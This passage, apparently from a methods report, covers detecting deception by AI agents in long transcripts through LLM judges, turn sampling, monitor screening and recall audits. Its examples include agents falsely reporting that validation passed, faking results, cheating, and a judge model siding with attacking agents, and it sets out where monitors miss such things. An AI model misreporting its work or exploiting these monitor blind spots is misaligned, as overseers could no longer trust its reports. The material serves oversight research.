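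Adjudication is practical only if readers record the evidence for their flags. Rereading 100 transcripts as long as the invented example would take 5,250 hours. If every flag cites the relevant turns and each decision takes ten minutes, the adjudicator needs about 17 hours. The experts in *DECOR* instead settled their disagreements by discussion, which resolved 86 of 1,200 labels but did not check the 1,114 on which they had agreed.

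Chen and Howe compared double reading with another use of the second reader's time, in which only one person searched each image but readers also received many extra images with known targets. The extra images raised the share containing a target from 4% to 44%. In the first experiment, readers using this method searched for an average of 22.8 seconds before reporting that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Across two small experiments, they appeared to find more targets but also raise more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that these readers were better at telling targets from other items, and did not recommend a clinical trial.

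A project can check for deceptions that both annotators missed by giving a fresh reader a random sample of the transcripts both labelled honest. When deception is rare, the sample has to be large. If four deceptive transcripts remain among 935 that both annotators labelled honest, a sample of 100 has about a 64% chance of containing none. Planted deceptions test for shared misses more directly.

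## How reliably do LLM judges read long transcripts?

Claude Opus 5.5 can read the invented transcript once for about $4, whereas two people and an adjudicator cost about $2,200. The cheaper reading is useful only if the judge connects the failed validation at turn 340 with the claim at turn 1,710. Unlike a human annotator, a judge doesn't have to remember what it read last week, but it can still miss or misinterpret a passage.

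### Setting up a judge

Researchers give a judge a rubric, the transcript and a format for its answer. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge on a version of the game Among Us, in which two of eight agents are secretly imposters who kill the others and try to hide it. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, receives definitions of 23 types of deception, the names of the imposters and the game log. For each deceptive act, it must return the type, the step number, the agent responsible, a word-for-word quotation and a one-sentence reason. It goes through each match twice, once for deceptive actions and once for deceptive statements.

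A program can check that each quotation appears in the log, but an accurate quotation doesn't make the label correct. A judge of the invented transcript could quote the claim that validation passed without looking for the failed run. For a deception like this one, the rubric should require quotations of both the claim and the earlier evidence against it.

The rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* requires the judge to identify who would be misled, what they would wrongly believe, and what evidence points to deliberate deception rather than a mistake. If the evidence is unclear, the judge must answer "none". This protects honest models from false accusations, but counting every "none" as honest may underestimate how common deception is. The judge also received the correct answer or the expected honest behaviour for each item, which an investigator reading a real transcript would not have.

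Small changes in the set-up can change the labels. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), LLM judges rated proposals that models had developed over several turns of conversation. A judge that checked each constraint separately had a kappa of only 0.56 with one that rated the constraints overall. Withholding the conversation made less difference. A judge that saw only the brief and the final proposal had a kappa of 0.74 with one that saw everything. But a finished proposal can be rated without its history, which is rarely true of a deceptive claim.

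Researchers also need to check how much of the transcript reaches the judge. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) tested an auditing tool that cuts the middle out of any prompt longer than 15,360 tokens. The tool shortened 17.3% of the prompts based on one coding agent's records and 42.2% of those based on another's. It would keep only about 30 of the invented transcript's 2,000 turns, all near the beginning or the end.

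### Missing a passage

Martin and Roger point out in *Classifier Context Rot* that transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. They found that leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, missed dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts. No monitor caught every attack in the longer transcripts.

Monitors did worst when the attack was in the middle. For a model that did not reason before answering, adding 500,000 tokens before the original transcript and 100,000 after it had a strong effect. The false claim in the invented transcript has about 855,000 tokens before it and 145,000 after it. *Classifier Context Rot* found that more reasoning usually helped, but GPT-5.4 did not benefit in one of the tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better. However, a dangerous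 action can be visible in one place, while the judge must notice two passages to catch the invented deception.

Long transcripts can also cause false alarms. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) lengthened records of agents making bank transfers. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless runs a higher average suspicion score than malicious ones. An investigator who read the highest-scoring runs first could do worse than one who chose at random. The invented transcript reaches 30,000 tokens at turn 60.

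*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted the items in six datasets by length and found that LLM judges were generally less accurate on longer items in three of them, with no single pattern across all six. Those items were long answers, and the results may not carry over to agent transcripts, because *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that judges' performance on free-response tasks did not predict their performance on agent tasks. A project therefore has to test its own judge on transcripts as long as those it will label. *Judge Reliability Harness* also found that smaller models could be as reliable as expensive ones.

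### Connecting distant passages

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested how length affects a monitor's ability to compare information from two records. The monitors had to decide whether an assistant had given one customer another customer's data. They received two runs of the same request and a rule for comparing the value the assistant stated in each. Xu varied the runs' length from 2 to 64 turns.

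Two of the seven monitors, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, were nearly perfect on short records but barely better than chance on long ones, losing up to 39 percentage points. The other five stayed level or improved by up to nine points. Results on short records did not predict which monitors would fail on long ones, and the average across all seven did not show the difference between them.

This result applies only when the monitor has both the second run and the comparison rule. With a single record, every monitor performed at chance at every length, because Xu designed the records so that one alone contained no evidence of a leak. In the invented transcript, both pieces of evidence are in one record, but they are 1,370 turns apart and no rule identifies them. The longest records in the test had only 64 turns.

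Researchers can shorten the distance between a false claim and the evidence against it by having a model summarise the transcript first, but the summaries may leave out that evidence. Summarising each block of 50 turns in 250 tokens leaves five tokens per turn. The summary may omit a failed run at turn 340 because the run looks routine until the agent makes the false claim 1,370 turns later. A judge that reads only the summaries might then see a report of success with nothing to contradict it.

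### Believing the agent or favouring a related model

Much of a transcript is the agent's description of its work, and a judge may accept that description. If an agent dismissed a failed validation as a fault in the test, a judge might repeat this explanation instead of checking whether a later run succeeded. When investigators analyzed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, a model they used for the analysis sided with the agents.

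The agents' own words can also make a judge's task unusually easy. The imposters in *Lies We Can See* wrote private notes about their actions, such as "I will fake a mission to blend in and avoid suspicion," and the judge used these notes as evidence. It might do worse with agents that don't describe their deception, or that give an innocent reason for the same behaviour.

*Confidently Deceptive* instructs its judge to treat everything in the material as evidence, not instructions. This may help when a transcript contains text addressed to the judge, but it does not help the judge recognise a false explanation that sounds plausible.

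A judge might also be lenient towards models from its own family. Ahn and colleagues compared five judges with human annotators on logs produced by two models. The figures below are kappas, and the last row shows how well two people agreed with each other.

| Judge | 48 logs from GPT-4.1-mini | 2 logs from Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.709 | 0.623 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.677 | 0.661 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.552 | 0.469 |
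| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.440 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.609 | 0.315 |
| Two people | 0.792 | 0.827 |

The Qwen judge did worse on logs from its own model than on logs from GPT-4.1-mini, and Kimi-K2.5 did better than it on the Qwen logs. Ahn and colleagues therefore found no sign that the Qwen judge had an advantage with its own family. The two GPT judges' performance dropped the most between the GPT logs and the Qwen logs, which would fit an advantage with their own family, but two logs are too few to tell. Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge's errors favoured the model it was judging.

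The results in *Confidently Deceptive* are similarly hard to interpret. Its judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, flagged 11% of responses from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on one benchmark, compared with 47% for a Qwen model and 57% for a GLM model. The judge may have been lenient towards a model from the same company, or GPT-OSS-20B may have been more honest. On another benchmark, where researchers told the models to give false answers, the judge flagged 99% of GPT-OSS-20B's responses, so it was not lenient towards that model in general.

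### Can a judge that agrees with people replace them?

Ahn and colleagues report a kappa of 0.792 between two people and 0.709 between a person and the Qwen judge, and conclude that the judge can serve as a "scalable substitute" for human annotation. Each of the 23 types of deception is rare at any one step, so kappa is close to the share of labels that two labellers have in common, roughly 79% for the two people and 71% for a person and the judge.

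Much of this gap seems to come from disagreement about where a deception occurred. When the same label at a nearby step also counts as a match, the judge scored 0.783 and the second person 0.805. Accepting nearby steps might be fine for finding out whether an imposter faked an alibi, but it might not be for establishing what an agent knew at a particular turn.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The second person's labels appear to cover only 10 of the 48 matches, so the two kappas come from different samples. The annotators were the game's main developers. They first labelled the logs using separate schemes, whereas the judge received the finished definitions. Ahn and colleagues also chose the Qwen judge partly because it had the highest kappa on these logs, which probably inflates its score slightly.

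Other projects make the same argument with simpler figures. *ProMemAgent* (2026), a study of AI assistants, argues that its judge is reliable because the judge agreed with two annotators 95.3% of the time on average, while the annotators agreed with each other 93.9% of the time. But these percentages include agreement expected by chance, which is very high when deception is rare.

A high kappa supports replacing people with an LLM judge only if the new transcripts resemble the ones in the test. The matches in *Lies We Can See* had a default limit of 200 steps, and annotators labelled every step by an imposter. The kappa of 0.709 is weak evidence of reliability on a run of 2,000 turns, especially since Martin and Roger found that models miss more as transcripts get longer. People may also label less accurately at that length, which would make their labels a poor standard for the judge.

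Deception was also common in these tests. One annotator found an average of 63 deceptive acts per match, and the judge knew which agents to look at. In *Confidently Deceptive*, after the researchers removed the unclear cases, the judge caught 88.9% of the responses that most annotators called deceptive and wrongly flagged 11.4% of those they called honest. Its precision was 94%, but the published figures imply that about two-thirds of the remaining responses were deceptive. With the same error rates on 1,000 transcripts of which 20 were deceptive, the judge would catch about 18 but also flag about 112 honest ones, giving a precision of about 14%.

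Finally, a judge may miss the same deceptions as human annotators, just as two annotators can. If the judge finds a deception that the annotators missed, a comparison with their labels counts it as a false alarm. Agreement with human labels therefore helps check whether a judge applies the rubric as people do, but it can't show that either finds most of the deception.

### When judges agree with each other

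*Confidently Deceptive* also gave the same rubric to three more judges and compared all four on 600 single responses, half of which GPT-5-nano had flagged. Kappa was 0.80 between GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, but only 0.39 between GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The paper notes that agreement between judges does not measure accuracy, because these responses have no true labels. The high kappa could mean that Luna and Sonnet are both right, or that they interpret doubtful cases the same way.

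An estimate of how often the models deceived would depend heavily on the choice of judge. The agreement figures imply that Gemini flagged about 150 of the 600 responses (25%), while each of the other judges flagged between 270 and 300 (45% to 50%). The majority view would support the higher figure, but three judges can make the same mistake.

### Improving a judge

Asking a more specific question can matter as much as the choice of model, which affected results in *Judge Reliability Harness* and the studies of long transcripts. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) asked two models to find rule violations in tasks that each contained two defects. When the prompt named the rule, recall for the targeted violation rose from 30.0% to 83.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 31.7% to 93.3% for GLM-5. The study does not report how many false alarms this caused. These gains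 suggest that naming particular forms of deception in the rubric may help LLM judges as well as people, though not with forms the rubric omits.

Running the same judge several times is less dependable. In the same study, taking the majority verdict of three runs raised DeepSeek's recall from 30.0% to 50.0%, while GLM-5's showed no detectable change. Voting can account for at most four percentage points of DeepSeek's 20-point gain. Its three runs must have averaged at least 46% recall, because 88.3% of the violations were caught by at least one run and 50.0% by at least two. The rest of the gain must have another cause, perhaps the sampling setting, which controls how much a model's answers vary.

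A panel of different judges can help if their errors are unrelated. The figures below use the earlier collection of 1,000 transcripts, 20 of them deceptive, and assume each judge has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%.

| Rule | Deceptive transcripts caught | Honest transcripts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 16 | 49 |
| Two of three judges, unrelated errors | about 18 | about 7 |
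| Any of three judges, unrelated errors | nearly 20 | about 140 |
| Three judges, identical errors | 16 | 49 |

An investigator might read everything that any judge flagged, while someone estimating a rate would do better with the majority rule. Neither rule helps if the judges make identical errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) proposes measuring how strongly judges' errors correlate and how much a panel improves on a single judge. Both measurements require some transcripts with trustworthy labels.

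Splitting a long transcript into chunks may reduce the problems caused by length, but a final step has to combine the evidence. A judge could read the invented transcript in 40 windows of 50 turns and list every test result and every claim made to the user, with turn numbers, and a final call could then compare the lists. With Opus 5.5, reading the 40 windows costs $4, writing 1,000 tokens of notes on each costs 80 cents in total, and reading the notes back costs 16 cents. This works only if the judge records both turns and the final call connects them. If the judge records each relevant turn 90% of the time and its omissions are independent, both turns reach the final call 81% of the time.

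Yang and colleagues propose a related two-stage design that uses a ledger. Ahn and colleagues instead divide the work by type of evidence, with separate passes for actions and statements, partly to keep prompts shorter. Their agreement figures don't show how well a single pass would have worked.

Requiring the judge to cite turns makes each flag quicker to check, as it does with human readers. This rule usually applies only to flags, so a judge that misses a deception doesn't have to cite anything. A stricter rubric could require evidence for all of the agent's important claims, including those the judge accepts. At turn 1,710, the judge would have to cite a successful validation run or report that it couldn't find one.

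## What can a sample of turns reveal, and what will it miss?

Two people need 105 hours to read the whole invented transcript. A project could save most of that time by having them read only some of the 2,000 turns. But to recognise the deception, an annotator may need to read both the failed validation at turn 340 and the false claim at turn 1,710.

### Drawing turns at random

A random 10% sample of the invented transcript contains 200 turns, or about 100,000 tokens. One person could read it in a little over five hours at Brysbaert's reading speed. The sample has a 10% chance of including turn 1,710 and about a 1% chance (200/2,000 × 199/1,999) of including both turn 1,710 and turn 340.

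A sample that covers a share *f* of the turns includes both turns in a particular pair with a probability of about *f*². A 50% sample includes both only one time in four. Annotators would have to read 71% of the transcript to have an even chance of getting both.

An agent that deceives repeatedly is easier to catch. Suppose *k* of the *N* turns are deceptive and annotators label *n* turns drawn at random, so that *f* = *n*/*N*. Then:

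chance of including at least one = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one deceptive turn if there are five, a 65% chance if there are ten, and a 90% chance if there are 22.

These figures assume that annotators recognise every deceptive turn they read. If their recall is *r*, *f* in the formula becomes *f* × *r*. With a recall of 80%, the chance of catching at least one of ten deceptive turns falls from 65% to 57%.

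The drop is much larger when the evidence is in a different turn from the claim. Suppose the agent claims in ten different turns that validation passed, and only turn 340 shows that it didn't. A 10% sample includes at least one of the claims 65% of the time, but includes both a claim and turn 340 only 6.5% of the time.

A project with many transcripts can avoid splitting pairs by sampling whole transcripts. For example, a project might have 1,000 transcripts of the same length as the invented one, 20 of which contain one deceptive pair each. Reading 10% of the turns in every transcript would take as long as reading 100 transcripts in full, but it would capture an average of only 0.2 complete pairs, compared with two from the full transcripts.

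*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, appears to have sampled whole transcripts. Its experts checked 313 runs, which contained 3,487 of the collection's 34,767 steps, or about 10%. This method doesn't help an investigator who has only one transcript.

### When a sample contains no deception

Suppose annotators label *n* independently drawn turns and find no deception. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three. After 300 draws without a case, the true rate could still be about 1%, since at that rate about one sample of 300 in twenty would contain no cases.

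A sample of 300 turns is 15% of the invented transcript. The limit is slightly lower than the rule suggests because annotators don't draw the same turn twice. If 18 of the 2,000 turns were deceptive, about one sample in twenty would contain none of them. If only one turn were deceptive, annotators would have to read 1,900 turns to have a 95% chance of including it.

The rule is more useful for a large collection, but ruling out low rates still requires a large sample. To rule out a deception rate above 0.05%, or one turn in 2,000, annotators would need to label 6,000 independent turns and find no deception.

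Imperfect recall raises the upper limit on the deception rate. If annotators catch 80% of the deceptive turns they read and flag none in a sample of 300, the limit is 1.25%. If they see each turn alone, their recall may be close to zero for claims that only an earlier turn contradicts. A sample with no flags is then almost no evidence that such claims are rare.

### Turns from the same transcript

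The rule of three assumes independent draws, but turns from the same transcript tend to be alike. An agent that misreports one test may misreport the next, while an agent with an easy task may have no reason to deceive. Intra-transcript correlation, written ρ, measures this similarity. It is zero when two turns from the same transcript are no more alike than two turns from different transcripts, and one when all the turns in a transcript have the same label.

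The design effect is the factor by which this similarity reduces the information in a sample. If annotators label *m* turns from each transcript:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Suppose annotators label ten turns from each of 20 transcripts, and ρ, the correlation between labels within a transcript, is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The 200 labels carry as much information about the deception rate as about 54 independent labels, and the margin of error is nearly twice what it would be if all 200 were independent. If none of the 200 turns is deceptive, the rate could still be as high as about 5.6%, rather than the 1.5% that the rule of three gives for 200 independent draws.

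Labelling one turn from each of 200 transcripts would avoid the problem, but annotators would have to work out what the agent was doing in every one. If it takes 20 minutes to understand a transcript and one minute to label a turn, ten hours is enough to label ten turns from each of 20 transcripts, or one turn from each of only 28. The clustered sample is the better use of time here, as long as the project reports its uncertainty correctly.

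Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, surveyed about 30 papers that used turn-level statistics to evaluate conversations with language models, and found that 26 did not correct for dependence between turns. Schessl then measured the effect of this omission in 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four chatbots. The conversations contained 11,639 pairs of turns, and an LLM judge had labelled which of the chatbots' replies were manipulative.

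Schessl tested whether these labels were associated with 66 measures of the conversation, such as how far the meaning had shifted since the previous turn. When the analysis treated all turns as independent, 81 associations were statistically significant. When it corrected for dependence between turns in the same conversation, 34 of the 81 (42%) were no longer significant.

To count as significant after correction, an association had to pass two tests. One uses lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between a measure's value at one turn and its value at the next:

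effective number of turns = *n* × (1 − ρ₁) / (1 + ρ₁)

The average autocorrelation ranged from 0.057 for shifts in meaning to 0.928 for running totals. At 0.928, the 11,639 pairs of turns carry about as much information as 435 independent pairs. A second test keeps turns from the same conversation together by resampling whole conversations 2,000 times and recalculating the association each time.

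The correction also helped predict which results would replicate. In 50 conversations that Schessl set aside, 57% of the associations that passed both tests appeared again, compared with 30% of those that failed. The 42% figure may not apply to other data, since it comes from five users and one language. The measures also describe the conversations' text, so they don't show how strongly deception labels would cluster.

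Lag-1 autocorrelation and intra-transcript correlation call for different ways of choosing turns. If neighbouring turns are alike but the similarity fades with distance, annotators can get more information by labelling turns that are further apart. For example, if the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.8 and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further turn, turns ten apart have a correlation of only about 0.11. But if some agents are more deceptive than others throughout a run, spacing out the turns within each transcript doesn't help, and annotators need more transcripts.

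### Choosing turns by position

In stratified sampling, annotators divide turns into groups and sample from each one. They could split the invented transcript into ten phases of 200 turns and read 20 turns from each. They would then see part of every phase, and their estimate of the deception rate would be more precise if deception is more common in some phases than in others. The invented deception would be no easier to find, because turn 1,710 still has a 10% chance of selection and the chance of selecting both turns in the pair is still 1%.

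Annotators could instead focus on the phases where they expect the most evidence. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied where evidence of failure appears in failed conversations and agent tasks. The five datasets covered customer support, appointment booking, appeals for charity donations, agents operating simulated apps, and agents doing household tasks in a text-based world. Three LLM judges read each failed run in full and scored every turn from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the failure.

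Highly relevant turns, those with an average score of at least 4, made up 4.7% to 11.3% of all turns, depending on the dataset. On average, the first one appeared 59.0% to 83.6% of the way through a run. Human annotators who checked 50 runs found the same pattern, and their scores correlated with the judges' scores at 0.49 to 0.74.

These runs were task failures rather than deceptions, and they were short, with median lengths of 21 to 53 turns. The judges also knew that each run had failed. They may have scored turns where a problem became obvious higher than turns where it began. The invented deception would only partly fit this pattern, because the false claim comes 85% of the way through the transcript but the failed validation comes at 17%.

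Suppose annotators sample late turns more heavily, taking 150 of their 200 turns from the last 800 and the other 50 from the first 1,200. The chance of including the false claim rises from 10% to 19%, but the chance of including both turns falls from 1% to 0.8%.

An estimate of the deception rate must also correct for some turns being more likely to be selected than others, so the project needs to record each turn's probability of selection. *Harness-Bench* (2026) recorded these probabilities when sampling whole runs. Its general sample contained 20 runs with full marks and 60 with lower scores for each combination of a model and the software that runs it.

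Successful runs matter in a sample meant to find deception. In the case described by Zhang and colleagues, the agent that faked a return label got a higher task score than the one that admitted the problem. Annotators who read only failed runs might never see this kind of deception.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests sampling transcripts across different lengths and scores, and deliberately including more cases from rare but important categories. It also recommends looking at successful runs with suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. The paper notes that much of the field's knowledge comes from blog posts and internal reports, and it does not test its sampling suggestions against each other.

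Length may be a useful guide to deception, but the evidence is weak. Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between run length and deception rate across 11 models in their consulting simulation. Runs were longer when a model needed more attempts to satisfy its supervisor, so difficulty with the work may have caused both the length and the deception. Short runs are worth checking too, since an agent that falsely reports success may finish early.

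Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts so that annotators can cover more transcripts. The first and last 100 turns of the invented transcript contain neither the failed validation nor the false claim. The last 400 turns include the claim and would take 10.5 hours to read. If the agent repeated the claim in its final message, an annotator could find it by reading only that message, but couldn't show that it was false.

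### Reading around an event

Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading a few turns on either side of a moment of interest, such as five before and five after. In the invented transcript, reading those 11 turns takes about 17 minutes. A window around turn 340 could show whether the agent noticed the failure and what it tried next, but the false claim comes 1,370 turns later, at turn 1,710, and a window there would leave out the evidence against it.

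Annotators also have to agree on where to centre the window. In *LongRCA Bench*, two people looking for the step where a run first went wrong chose steps within five of each other in 50.3% of cases, so a window of five steps either side of one person's choice would have excluded the other's about half the time. In 38.1% of cases, their choices were more than 20 steps apart.

Xu and colleagues compared a very narrow window with the full history. In their consulting simulation, a model had up to three attempts at each of 14 tasks while a second model supervised it. About half the tasks included an event that added pressure, such as losing part of a survey dataset. Xu and colleagues ran each of 11 models 20 times, and an auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5, labelled every round using the full history. The share of rounds it flagged ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for an older DeepSeek model.

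For four models, they published a comparison with the auditor that saw only the step after each event:

| Model | Flagged from one step | Flagged with full history | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.2% | 24.8% | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 31.1% | 33.5% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 63.7% | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 70.5% | 79.3% | 8.8 |

Xu and colleagues report that the auditor with the full history identified "7.1% more deceptive instances". That figure matches the average increase in percentage points, from 43.2% of rounds to 50.3%, which is a relative increase of about 16%. They also write that up to 12.6% of the additional cases involved subtle omissions or delayed misrepresentations. But 12.6 is the difference for GPT-4o in the table, so it probably isn't a share of the additional cases.

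The differences for Gemini and DeepSeek V3.1 are small compared with the uncertainty in each rate. More importantly, the additional flags may not be correct. Xu and colleagues had three experts label 155 rounds from ten complete runs, and report a kappa of 0.732 between the auditor and the experts. If the auditor and the experts flagged similar shares of rounds, that kappa implies they disagreed on roughly 9 to 13 rounds per 100. The full history added only about seven flags per 100 rounds, so auditor errors could account for all of them.

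Xu and colleagues do not report a separate check of the additional flags, which would help settle this. The 155 rounds also came from only ten runs, so the kappa is less precise than it would be with 155 independent rounds. In another check, an expert spent three hours on a single run of 16 rounds and disagreed with the auditor once. The auditor had flagged a numerical threshold as false because it was not in the cited file, but the expert considered it a legitimate proposal.

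The auditor's prompt may also have led to extra flags. It contained the complete history, including rounds after the one the auditor was judging, so the auditor could have used information that the model did not have at the time.

Even so, some of the deceptions in the study would be hard to recognise from one step. The supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to specify the round when it cited a document. Gemini later claimed to have "internalized" the requirements while still citing documents incorrectly. An annotator would need to see the earlier warnings to tell that this was more than a careless citation.

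Xu and colleagues also describe chains of deception, in which small departures from the instructions grew into fabrication over one or two rounds. An annotator who finds one deceptive turn should read the turns around it, although reading a window of turns is a poor way to find contradictions between distant ones. The study has little bearing on deception about tool results, because its models had no tools.

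### Starting from what the agent reported

An annotator can also start from the turns where the agent reports to someone and search back for the evidence behind each claim. Dubois and colleagues don't describe this method. The closest thing in their guide is dividing a transcript into planning, execution and reporting so that a scanner can examine each separately.

For the invented transcript, the annotator would first list every message in which the agent tells its user about its progress. Software can often do this, because many logs record each message's sender and recipient. At turn 1,710, the annotator would note the claim that validation passed, and that a successful validation run on the current version of the work would make it true. They would then search backwards through earlier turns for validation runs.

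If the search finds a later run that succeeded, the claim may be true. If the most recent run is the failure at turn 340, the annotator still has to check that the agent could see that result and had not already reported it.

Suppose the agent sends its user 40 reports, each with one important claim. Reading them takes about an hour, and searching for evidence on each claim for ten minutes adds 6.7 hours. The total is less than eight hours, compared with 52.5 hours for reading everything. If the annotator finds the relevant evidence for 80% of claims, they have an 80% chance of finding the invented deception. The table compares this with the other methods.

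| Turns that annotators read | Number of turns | Includes the false claim | Includes both turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 200 | 10% chance | 1% chance |
| 20 turns from each of ten phases | 200 | 10% chance | 1% chance |
| 150 of the last 800 turns and 50 of the rest | 200 | 19% chance | 0.8% chance |
| First and last 100 turns | 200 | no | no |
| Last 400 turns | 400 | yes | no |
| Five turns either side of the failed validation | 11 | no | no |
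| Every report, then a search for evidence | 40, plus searches | yes | if the search succeeds |

A model can also narrow the reading by suggesting where to look. *SearchAuditor* (2026) used this approach to study why agents that look up information fail. The failed runs averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens, which the project considered too long to read in full without guidance. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore read each complete run first and proposed passages where something might have gone wrong. Annotators checked every proposal against the run and could correct it, discard it or move the critical step to an earlier decision. Annotators who rely on such suggestions could still miss a cause that the model did not mark.

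A keyword search can miss evidence that is phrased in other words. When Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals by searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", they found a few cases but missed others that models had phrased differently. The failed validation might appear in the log only as a low score or an error code, so an annotator who searches for "validation" could wrongly conclude that the agent never ran the test.

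An agent can also make misleading claims outside its messages to the user, in a file, a code comment or a message to another agent. The list of reports has to include all of these, and for some agents it would cover a large part of the transcript. An annotator who doesn't have time to check every report can check a random sample, or prioritize those flagged by a monitor that uses little compute.

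The estimated rate is also now per report instead of per turn. One deceptive report out of 40 is 2.5%, whereas one deceptive turn out of 2,000 is 0.05%. The rate per report may be more useful because it leaves out the many turns in which the agent tells nobody anything. But agents that report more often have more opportunities to deceive, so a comparison between models should also give the number of reports.

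The method works less well for omissions, because they leave no false claim to check. If the invented agent had never mentioned the failed validation, all 40 reports might have been accurate. To find omissions, an annotator has to list the serious failures in the tool results and check whether later reports mention them. This takes longer because tool results usually make up much more of a transcript than reports do. The annotator also has to judge which failures the user needed to know about.

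## Can cheap monitors decide which transcripts people read?

A person needs almost eight hours to check every report an agent makes in a transcript as long as the invented one. Checking 10,000 such transcripts would take about 77,000 hours, so people can look at only a small share. A monitor can help choose which ones by automatically giving each transcript or turn a suspicion score. People then read whatever scores highest.

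### Screening in stages

A project can run several monitors from cheapest to most expensive, so that each step handles only what the cheaper ones passed on. The table shows a five-stage screen applied to the invented transcript, in which validation fails at turn 340 but the agent claims at turn 1,710 that it passed.

| Stage | What it reads | Cost per transcript | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
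| Keyword search | Exact words and patterns | Almost nothing | The word "validation", which also appears in honest transcripts |
| Small classifier | Word counts or the order of tool calls | Almost nothing | A claim of success with no successful run before it, if its training data contained that pattern |
| Cheap LLM | Windows of 50 turns | About 12 cents | Either turn, but not the conflict between them |
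| Strong LLM | The whole transcript | About $4 | The conflict between the two turns |
| Person | The cited turns and any related evidence | Ten minutes or more | Whether a later run succeeded, which would make the claim true |

Later stages can remove false alarms, but they can't recover a transcript that an earlier stage dropped. Here the strong LLM is the first stage likely to connect the two turns, but it won't receive the transcript if the cheap LLM labels every window harmless. The losses also compound. If each of the four automatic stages passes on 95% of the deceptive transcripts it receives, only 81% reach a person. The early stages should therefore err on the side of passing on too many transcripts.

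A team that keeps its logs can run a better screen over the dropped transcripts later, but it first needs a reason to suspect that the original screen missed something. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, a keyword search missed most of the relevant activity.

### What a good screen achieves

Suppose a project has 10,000 transcripts, of which 1% are deceptive, and its screen as a whole flags 85% of the deceptive transcripts and 5% of the others. Both rates are in the range that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported for monitors on its MALT transcripts.

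| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 495 | 580 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 9,405 | 9,420 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

People read 580 transcripts, 85 of them deceptive, and leave 15 deceptive ones unread. About one in seven of the transcripts they read is deceptive, compared with one in a hundred in a random sample.

Even with this saving, very long transcripts would take too long to read in full. If all 580 transcripts were as long as the invented one, reading them would take more than 30,000 hours. Spending ten minutes per flag to check only the cited turns would take 97 hours.

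### Auditing the unflagged transcripts

A team that labels only the 580 flagged transcripts can measure the screen's precision, about 15%, but not its recall, which depends on how many deceptive transcripts the screen missed. The team would find the same 85 deceptive and 495 honest transcripts whether the screen had missed 15 deceptive transcripts, for a recall of 85%, or 765, for a recall of 10%. The false positive rate would also be similar, at 5.0% in the first case and 5.4% in the second.

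To estimate recall, people have to read some of the 9,420 unflagged transcripts. A random sample of 300 contains about half a missed case on average, and has a 62% chance of containing none. If people find none, then by the rule of three up to about 1% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 94, could still be deceptive. Recall could then be as low as 85 / (85 + 94), or 47%. If people catch only 80% of the deceptions they read, the upper limit on missed cases rises to about 118.

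Enlarging the audit raises the recall it can demonstrate only slowly. To show that recall is at least 80%, people would have to read about 1,330 unflagged transcripts, more than twice the number the screen flagged, and find no deception. If the screen had missed 15 deceptive transcripts, there would be only about a one-in-ten chance that a sample of that size contained none of them.

Auditors can instead focus on transcripts that scored just below the threshold, which is better for finding misses but worse for limiting how many could remain. Suppose 12 of the 15 misses are among the 920 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts. If people read 200 of those and 100 of the other 8,500, they find 2.6 misses on average, compared with 0.5 if they read 300 unflagged transcripts at random. But if they find none in the 100, there could still be up to 255 misses among the 8,500.

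Auditing unflagged transcripts is more informative when there are fewer of them. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 monitor about 1,600 transcripts of research agents, and the monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%). The company is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because the agents' attempts still tend to appear in their reasoning. Reading 300 of the remaining transcripts without finding another case would be much stronger evidence. It would limit the missed cases to about 16 and, if the 39 flags are correct, put recall above 70%.

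In *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the UK AI Security Institute recommends checking a subset of an automatic scanner's results against human labels. The subset can only be used to measure recall if it includes transcripts in which the scanner found nothing.

### How monitors perform in tests

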